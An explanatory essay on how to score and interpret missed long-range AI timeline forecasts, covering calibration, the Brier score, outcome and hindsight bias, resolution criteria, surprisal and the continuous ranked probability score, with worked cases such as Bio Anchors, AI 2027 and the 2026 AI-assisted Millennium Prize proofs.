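# When a long-range forecast misses: scoring surprise and updating beliefs about AI timelines

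## What a forecast about a date claims, and what it means for it to be wrong

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as winning at a difficult game or doing most human jobs. Forecasters call such an estimate a timeline. In careful use, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates, with 100% of the probability divided among the years in which the event might happen and, usually, the chance that it never will. Researchers and forecasting sites have published timelines for long enough that we can now check the older ones against events. Some milestones came decades earlier than expected, and others have still not come.

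Suppose that at the end of 2015 a forecaster gave an event a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and it happened in 2023. Whether the forecaster was wrong depends on what "wrong" means, and it can mean several things here. One could say the forecaster was wrong because they called the event unlikely and it happened, or that they weren't because events with a 10% chance do happen about one time in ten.

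### Reading a distribution over dates

The 10% is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. A timeline is a consistent set of such credences. Here is an invented timeline for the same forecaster at the end of 2015.

| Period | Chance that the event happens in the period | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2025 | 10% | 10% |
| 2026–2035 | 30% | 40% |
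| 2036–2045 | 20% | 60% |
| 2046–2055 | 15% | 75% |
| 2056–2065 | 10% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | – |

The last column is a running total of the one before it. Plotting that total against time gives the cumulative curve, which never falls.

The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, so it lies where the cumulative curve crosses 50%. The curve is at 40% at the end of 2035, 10 points short of the median. If the next decade's 20% is spread evenly, at 2 points a year, those 10 points take five years, and the median is the end of 2040. Other percentiles are found the same way. The 10th is the end of 2025 and the 75th is the end of 2055. The 90th is after 2065, unless the forecaster puts more than 10% on "never", in which case there is no 90th percentile.

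The mode is the most likely year or, in a table this coarse, the most likely decade, which here is 2026–2035. It comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the event will not have happened by 2036, but someone who hears only that it will "most likely" come in 2026–2035 will probably expect to have seen it by then.

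Real AI forecasts have the same lopsided shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses when Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a single year conveys almost none of this. Most listeners would take "four years" to mean something like three to five, and would start complaining once the year had passed.

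### Four complaints about one forecast

Given the event of 2023 and the table above, a critic could make any of four complaints, and critics often conflate them.

One complaint is that the median was off by about 17 years. This is true, but it is a weak complaint because an event almost never lands exactly on the median, and half the time it should come earlier. How bad a 17-year miss is depends on how widely the forecaster spread the probability. A forecaster with the same median who had put all the probability between 2035 and 2045 would have ruled out what happened.

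Another is that the probability was low. This too is a plain fact about the record. The forecaster gave 10% to arrival by the end of 2025, and a rival who had given 40% would have put four times as much on the truth. (Surprisal, a measure in bits, turns the lowness of a probability into a number.)

A more serious complaint is that the forecaster is badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, and one result can't show that it is bad unless the forecaster was certain. A single event happens either 0% or 100% of the time, so if one result were enough, everyone who ever expressed a doubt would be badly calibrated. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff made this point in a 1975 paper that a medical journal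 later reprinted, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). If someone says that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%, nobody can prove it wrong. Because no such war happened, only an estimate of 100% can be proved wrong.

The last complaint is that the reasoning was poor. A forecaster can reach 10% through months of careful study or by picking a number that sounds modest. A critic can't tell which from the 2023 event alone, and has to find out what the forecaster knew in 2015 and how they used it.

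The result by itself shows that the median was off and that the probability was low. It is at most weak evidence about calibration or reasoning.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Weather forecasters make enough forecasts for their calibration to be checked directly. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and counted how often it rained. When the stated chance was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When it was 40–59%, it rained 29% of the time, and when it was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. These forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but overstated the chance of rain across most of the scale.

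A check like this needs stated probabilities, and old forecasts often lack them. Luke Muehlhauser looked into the track record of long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2019 and found that most forecasting exercises gave little or no indication of confidence. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is very well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Muehlhauser also points out that a forecaster can easily look calibrated by giving a 50% chance of heads on many fair coin flips.

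Brier's paper contains a weather version of the coin trick, in which it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A good score therefore has to reward telling rainy occasions from dry ones as well as getting the frequencies right.

For one yes-or-no event, the modern Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score. On that scale, the actual forecasts for the ten occasions scored 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

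A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to an event that happened by the end of 2025 has a squared error of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, while a rival who gave it 40% has 0.36. Had 2025 ended without the event, their scores would have been 0.01 and 0.16, and the rival would have looked worse.

Brier worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather and report whatever number scored best. A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if forecasters cannot lower their expected penalty by stating a distribution other than the one they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other distribution raises their expected penalty.

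It takes one line of algebra to see that the Brier score is strictly proper. Say the forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*. With probability *q* the event happens and the penalty is (1 − *p*)²; with probability 1 − *q* it does not happen and the penalty is *p*². The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't control the second term on the right. The first term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe. The numbers below are for a forecaster who believes the probability is 10%.

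| Stated probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.130 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

The squaring matters because a penalty equal to the distance between *p* and *y* would push people to round their forecasts to 0% or 100%. Under that rule, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.1(1 − *p*) + 0.9*p*, or 0.1 + 0.8*p*, and would do best to state 0%.

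The forecaster who gave 10% and scored 0.81 did badly on this question, but an honest, well-calibrated forecaster should expect that result on a tenth of such questions. This is why Waghmare and Ziegel compare forecasters by their average score over many events. They caution that proper rules all rank the perfect forecaster first but can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Choosing a rule therefore partly means choosing which mistakes matter. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score.

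### Judging by the result

People slide easily from "it happened" to "the forecast was careless", and psychologists have studied two routes by which they get there.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a set of medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged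 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure. Of the last eight students, who were also asked whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no but still showed the bias.

In medical cases, people may suspect that the physician knew something more. A further experiment ruled this out by using a fair roulette wheel with odds that everyone knew. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, even though the odds were identical.

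Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the surgery result in a much larger sample in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They showed 692 people one version each of the bypass case, and the average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike the students of 1988, most of these participants thought that the outcome should count, so their gap may reflect a considered, if mistaken, view of what makes a decision good rather than a slip. But the 44 who said the outcome should not count also rated the decision higher after success.

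Baron and Hershey describe two fair ways to use an outcome. If the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad. A result can also be evidence about the odds, as when someone draws a red card from a deck and nobody knows how many red cards it holds. AI forecasting is much more like drawing from that deck than betting on the roulette wheel, because nobody could look up the true chance of the 2023 event. That the event happened should shift opinion about how AI progresses, by an amount that depends on how strongly the competing views had predicted it.

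Hindsight bias distorts the probability people assign to an event, because once they know it happened, they think it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff had participants read a 150-word account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then divide 100% among four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four others also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, which was false for most of them. Participants who weren't told an outcome gave British victory 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, across four events, participants gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

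Fischhoff's hindsight experiments have replicated less consistently than the work on outcome bias. FORRT's online replication atlas, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found a medium-sized effect. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025), had 431 Brazilians repeat the second experiment, in which people try to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and found no significant difference. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites evidence from many other experimental and real-world settings. Hindsight bias is therefore probably real even if the Gurkha result does not hold up, though its size in any particular case is unknown.

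Some philosophers doubt that hindsight bias is a bias at all. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, imagines someone who has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember a formula. Depending on how the calculation is done, an exposed person's chance of cancer comes out as 99.9% or 0.1%. Someone who then learns that the person did get cancer can reasonably conclude that the data had pointed to 99.9% all along. Outcomes thus help people interpret evidence that is hard to read. Gerken, in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, replies that psychologists often recognise this and take it into account. Hedden also grants that people can shift their views further than the evidence warrants.

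Suppose a 2015 forecast gave an AI event a 10% chance, and the event came in 2023. A reviewer may fairly suspect that the evidence in 2015 justified more than 10%, but can easily take that suspicion too far. What the forecaster believed in 2015 is a separate question, and memory is a poor guide to it even for reasonable people. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* that people who are unsure what they used to think, and who trust their own judgment, should raise their estimate of their earlier credence once the event has happened. Fischhoff's retrospective finds that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it. With a probability written down in 2015, the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory, provided they can work out which event it was about.

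## Establishing what was forecast and whether it has happened

Before scoring an old forecast, a reviewer has to recover its exact wording, the full probability distribution, the date it was made, and the resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. People tend to remember only a name and a year, as in "researchers said 2054", which isn't enough to check the forecast. The reviewer needs the date to work out the deadline for a forecast such as "within ten years". The date also shows how much the forecaster could have known, since a forecast about AI from 2020 rests on far less evidence than one from 2025.

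A forecast's wording includes any conditions attached to it. Suppose a forecaster expects an event by 2030 "assuming no deliberate slowdown", and companies then slow down deliberately. If 2030 passes without the event, the forecast has not failed, because its condition did not hold.

### Four forecasts about a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven hard problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six were a natural test of whether AI could do original mathematics, and several groups of forecasters made numerical forecasts about AI solving them.

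A December 2024 survey of 1,580 people who publish at leading AI conferences asked when AI would solve a problem of this kind (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Their median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. Todd, who joined that panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by December 2027, probably in answer to the panel's question. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability…* (2024) drew 17 forecasters.

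| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median about 2054 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assists in solving one | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, question opened October 2024 | An AI system "operating independently" solves one or shows that it is undecidable, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes the proof | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 |
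| Benjamin Todd | Probably the panel's event | 7% by December 2027 |

The panel's event is the easiest of these to satisfy, because AI only has to help substantially. The Metaculus event is the hardest, because the AI has to work independently and a journal has to publish the result. A consistent forecaster would therefore give the panel's event at least as high a probability as the Metaculus event. Yet the Metaculus forecasters gave 26.5% to the harder event before 2030, while the median panel member gave 20% to the easier one by 2030, so the two groups disagreed by more than those percentages suggest.

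If the panel's probability rises in a straight line from 20% in 2030 to 60% in 2040, it reaches 50% in 2037 or 2038, some 16 years before the surveyed researchers' median. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the gap may come from the words "substantially assist" as well as from a real difference in optimism.

A group's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. A quarter of the panel gave less than 30% by 2040 and another quarter gave more than 81%, so "the experts said 60%" describes neither group well. The Metaculus median changes as people revise their answers, so anyone who quotes it should give the date.

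### What the proofs of 2026 settle

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous AI agents under their direction found a case in which the equations "blow up". The proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

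On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force acting on the fluid. According to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026), many mathematicians regard this version as the real problem, though Buckmaster and Alpöge had yet to release a key calculation. The same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

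By the panel's wording, the forecast event happened in 2026, because AI at least substantially assisted, whatever share of the credit belongs to people. The proofs very probably settle the surveyed researchers' question too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the previous edition of that survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. If the 2024 edition kept that definition, AI met it by September 2026 at the latest, about 28 years before the median date. Todd called his own 7% "woefully off" in October, before the Riemann proof.

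The Metaculus question stays formally open because a peer-reviewed journal must first publish a proof, and Alpöge released no conventional paper for one to review. Someone will also have to decide whether the AI was "operating independently". The Navier–Stokes proof could be judged either way, since OpenAI's agents were autonomous but mathematicians directed them. Alpöge's proof sounds like a collaboration. In his own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

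The prize will take longer. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* explains that a solution has to appear in a refereed journal or similar, wait at least two years and win broad acceptance among mathematicians. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded the prize in 2010. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) came three days after OpenAI's. According to Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende…* (2026), the institute will not validate the solution for at least two years, and will consider whether it depends crucially on earlier findings. The institute commented on the Riemann proof on 4 December, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that computer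 verification alone does not meet the rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. A forecasting question on whether AI work will win the prize therefore can't resolve "yes" before late 2028.

The Riemann proof dates from November 2026, but it will have a later date if a journal publishes it and a still later one if the institute awards the prize. November 2026 is the right date for checking whether someone was too cautious about AI's abilities, but not for scoring the Metaculus forecasters, because some of them may have allowed several years for slow journal publication. A reviewer should record both the date of the achievement and the date of formal resolution, and state which one each verdict uses.

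### Transformative AI and economic growth

Everyone agrees that something happened with the Millennium problems, but people disagree about the criteria. Forecasts of transformative AI are harder to review because the term's best-known definition depends on something nobody can observe directly.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published Bio Anchors, a model that forecasts when transformative AI will arrive by estimating when enough computation to train it will be affordable. Her median estimate was about 2050. By transformative AI she meant software that changes the course of the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she measured by economic growth. World economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would have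 to raise growth to 20–30% a year if people used it everywhere it was profitable. At 20% a year, the economy doubles in just under four years.

Growth like that would be hard to miss, and it has not happened. Todd reviewed the evidence in October 2026 and found no large effects on GDP or employment so far. It is implausible that the AI of late 2026 could already raise growth tenfold and that firms have just been slow to adopt it, since firms all over the world would have to be passing up enormous profits. GDP figures can't directly rule this out, however, because the definition concerns what the software would do if people used it wherever doing so was profitable.

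No outcome has yet tested Cotra's median, and people who call it a failure are usually comparing it with newer forecasts. Ord's essay for Forethought describes a graph in which, over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board) fell from about 50 years away to about 5. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the *AI 2027* forecasters, puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

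Newer forecasters have seen more evidence than Cotra had, so their disagreement is a reason to doubt 2050, though a weaker one than an actual outcome would be. Their forecasts also often concern a different event. AI that can do all white-collar work is a milestone of ability, while Cotra's milestone is about growth, and a person could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2040. Other newer forecasts concern events even less like hers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives even odds that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The newer dates may also turn out to be wrong. If they prove much too early, Cotra's 2050 will deserve some credit for having pointed to a later date.

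### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took the title to mean that the authors were confident of that year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tries to correct this, saying that they were never confident of any particular year. The year 2027 was a mode, and their medians for AGI at publication were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they began the first draft in January 2024.

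| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the project released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their prediction. *The Guardian* wrote in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". The authors object that *The Guardian* and others compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's output at median settings, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo an output based on Lifland's settings. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as the authors assume, Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and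 a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

The journalists were not entirely to blame. The authors admit they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Ord expects that if 2027 passes without incident, the reports of a firm prediction will lead some people to dismiss the authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI.

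Even a careful record like this one mixes forecasts of different events. Kokotajlo's November 2020 statement was about a "point of no return", and his November 2023 statement was about automating 99% of fully remote jobs. For 2018, the authors have only a forecast of a 30% chance by 2040, from which they guess a median of about 2070.

By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had changed their forecast again. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and later at about 75%. But 2027 has not yet begun,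 so anyone who declared that the forecast had failed in January 2026, or that it had been vindicated in November, was reacting to a change in the forecasters' opinions.

### How wording moves the answer

A reviewer who has found a question's exact wording still has to ask how much the wording affected the answer. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another question, which 774 researchers answered, was about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

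Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full-automation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest case first may well lead people to give a later date. The format of the answer also mattered. The result was 17 years away when people named the year by which they would give HLMI a 50% chance, but 34 years away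 when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a far larger effect in a Forecasting Research Institute survey on human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

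Suppose that machines become able to do every job in 2050. A reviewer who had kept only the HLMI figure would conclude that the forecast was off by three years, while one who had kept only the full-automation figure would conclude that it was off by 66. Later accounts tend to keep the HLMI figure. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), gives 2047 as the survey's result and mentions full automation when discussing the limitations of surveys. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. A reviewer who can't combine them should at least report both.

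The 2047 figure is also an aggregate rather than a typical respondent's answer. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%. The AI Impacts reanalysis finds that taking the median of the curves instead would change the numbers a lot, but expresses very little confidence that this would be better.

### Thresholds that blur close up

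Better wording helps only up to a point, because some milestones have no sharp boundary. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers at the bottom can see the cloud clearly, so they pack ropes for the poor visibility inside and cameras for the view from above. As they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that nobody can say when they entered the cloud. Similarly, the concept of AGI is useful for planning from a distance but much less useful once AGI is close.

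Ord thinks AI is now in the haze. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the best existing systems already count as AGI, but he would set the bar somewhat higher. He forecasts "transformative AI", by which he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Doubling progress is a much lower bar than Cotra's tenfold acceleration of growth, so his median of 2038 and hers of 2050 are for different events.

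Ord's argument is a good defence of forecasting vague milestones, but it doesn't help the reviewer who later has to score the forecasts. The reviewer can set the earliest date at which a lenient reader would say the event had happened and the earliest at which a strict reader would. For AGI, the lenient date is no later than February 2026, and the strict date has not come. The vagueness matters only if a forecast's score depends on which date the reviewer picks. In that case the forecast was too vague to settle the matter, and the reviewer should say so.

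## Measuring how surprising an arrival date is

Critics usually measure a forecast's miss from its median. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds most of the premises of Cotra's Bio Anchors model impressively correct but its conclusion "twenty years too late". That is roughly the gap between the model's median, in the early 2050s, and the dates many forecasters now favour.

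Suppose transformative AI arrives by the end of 2032, about 21 years before the median. How surprising that would be depends on the probability the forecast gave to arrival by then, which was about 10%. It would be a mild surprise, slightly less likely than three heads in a row, and equally mild if the median had been 2045 or 2090 with the same 10% probability by 2032.

A review of timelines by the research group Epoch AI shows that you can infer little about the probability of early dates from a forecast's median. The last column gives the surprisal, in bits, if the event happens by 2030.

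| Forecast | Median | Chance by 2030 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in 2022 | 2059 | 12% | 3.1 |
| Bio Anchors | 2052 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Semi-informative priors | After 2100 | 6% | 4.1 |
| Whole brain emulation | 2064 | 1% | 6.6 |

The semi-informative priors model treats AI research as a long run of failed trials and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds. Its median is at least 48 years later than Bio Anchors', but its probability of early arrival is nearly the same. The surveyed researchers' median was also later than Bio Anchors', but they gave early arrival a higher probability. These forecasts aren't directly comparable, because they concern different events (the last one in the table is about simulating a human brain in a computer) and Epoch AI filled some gaps by fitting curves.

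### The probabilities in Bio Anchors

Cotra's model puts the chance that the necessary computation will be affordable at about 10% by 2032, 50% by 2053 and 78% by 2100. The remaining 22% covers later dates and the possibility that it never becomes affordable.

Other summaries of the report agree with these figures. Epoch AI gives probabilities of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with the 10th percentile in 2031 and the median in 2052. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives 8%, 46% and 78% for the same years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also puts the median at 2052. The one-year differences are probably due to rounding.

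Paying for the computation and doing the training would delay the arrival of transformative AI past the date it becomes affordable, though a cheaper method could bring it forward. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, says that the curve can roughly be read as the chance that transformative AI has been developed. He adds that, by the report's own account, it is likely to be too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative more than 50 years out.

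In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls that her own forecast in 2020 was roughly 15% by 2036, close to the model's 17%. She also says her probabilities fluctuated enough that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on another day. The model's 10% for 2032 is therefore only a rough estimate of what she believed, and if anything slightly too high.

Cotra seems to have foreseen how people would quote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She calls the report a work in progress and asks readers not to spread it by, for example, "just posting key graphics on Facebook or Twitter".

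### The percentile of the arrival date

The simplest measure is the percentile at which the event landed. If *F*(*t*) is the probability the forecast gave to arrival by date *t*, and the event arrives at date *y*, then

percentile = 100 × *F*(*y*).

In Bio Anchors, the 10th percentile for arrival is the end of 2032 and the 50th is the end of 2053. For a well-calibrated forecaster, a tenth of events arrive at or before the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on.

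A reviewer who would have called the forecast a failure just as readily if AI had come very late should count both ends of the scale. Even if the forecast is well calibrated, there is a one in five chance that the date falls in either the earliest tenth or the latest tenth. So "the date was in the extreme 10%" is weaker evidence against the forecast than it sounds if the reviewer chose the end after seeing the result.

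We can't rank forecasters by the percentile at which an event fell in their forecasts. If one person spreads the probability evenly over a thousand years and another puts it all in one decade, the event may fall at the 50th percentile of both forecasts, but only the narrow one would have helped anyone plan.

### Surprisal

Surprisal does depend on how thinly the forecaster spread the probability. If *p* is the probability given to what happened,

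surprisal = −log₂ *p*.

Halving an event's probability adds one bit of surprise. In UMSL's *Examples of Surprisal*, a correct guess on a true-or-false question carries 1 bit, and a correct guess among four choices carries 2 bits. A wrong guess among four choices has a probability of 75%, so it carries only 0.4 bits. Bio Anchors put the probability of arrival by 2032 at 10%, so arrival by then would carry −log₂ 0.10, or 3.3 bits. If Cotra had said 20%, it would carry 2.3 bits, and if she had said 5%, it would carry 4.3. A reviewer shouldn't make much of a one-bit difference, because a forecaster's stated probability could easily vary by a factor of two from one day to another.

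The measured surprise also depends on how finely the reviewer describes the outcome. The model put about 1.5% on the year 2032 itself, so an arrival in 2032 scores about 6 bits of surprise if the reviewer scores the exact year. Scoring the exact month adds another 3.6 bits. All these numbers are correct, but they measure the surprise of different outcomes, so it would be a mistake to compare one forecaster's score for "by 2032" with another's for "in 2032". When forecasters are scored on the same question, using finer intervals often has little effect on how they compare. For instance, if each of them spreads a year's probability evenly over its months, moving from years to months adds the same 3.6 bits to everyone's score.

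The most likely single years for arrival in the model are 2038 to 2045, at about 2% each. Arrival in any one of those years scores 5.6 bits, more than the 3.3 bits for arrival by 2032. But nobody would be startled by an event happening in its most likely year, so improbability alone can't be what people mean by surprise.

### The continuous ranked probability score

Surprisal takes no account of how close the rest of the forecast came. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does. To compute it, imagine putting the same yes-or-no question on every date: has the event happened yet? The forecast probability of "yes" is *F*(*t*). The truth, *h*(*t*), is 0 before the event arrives and 1 from then on. The squared difference is the Brier score for that date, and the CRPS adds these up over all dates:

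CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*t*) − *h*(*t*)]² d*t*.

A lower score is better. The Brier scores are each proper, so their sum is too. The sum is in years, and a forecaster who is certain of a single date scores the number of years they missed by.

Bio Anchors leaves a 22% chance that the event doesn't happen by 2100, and some of that may be the chance that it never happens. If the event does happen, that part of the forecast stays wrong on every later date, so the sum grows without limit. Stopping the sum at a date fixed in advance prevents this and keeps the score proper. The figures below stop at the end of 2100. They start from 0% at the end of 2020 and interpolate linearly from there through the model's probabilities for 2032, 2053 and 2100.

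| Transformative AI arrives at the end of | Percentile | CRPS in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 10 | 17.0 |
| 2042 | 29 | 10.9 |
| 2053 | 50 | 8.6 |
| 2100 | 78 | 21.8 |

For an arrival in 2032, the dates before it add only 0.04 years to the score, because the model's probability of arrival by then was low and arrival had not yet happened. Between 2032 and 2053, the model's probability rises from 10% to 50% when the right answer is 100%, which adds 10.6 years. The dates from 2053 to 2100 add another 6.4 years.

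The straight lines are a little crude. They pass through 60% in 2070, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) reports more than 65% from Cotra's model for that year. Bending the line to pass through 65% instead lowers the score for 2032 from 17.0 to 16.2.

A forecaster certain of 2053 would have scored 21 years for the same arrival, so the wide spread of Bio Anchors improved its score. Someone who believed the model should have expected a score of about 15 years, which is the average over the model's own probabilities. By this measure, an arrival in 2032 would be only slightly worse than an ordinary result.

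### Near misses

Two hypothetical forecasters each give a 10% chance that an event arrives at the end of 2032, and it does. One puts the remaining 90% on the end of 2033, and the other puts it on the end of 2090. Both have a surprisal of 3.3 bits, but their ranked scores are 0.8 years and 47 years.

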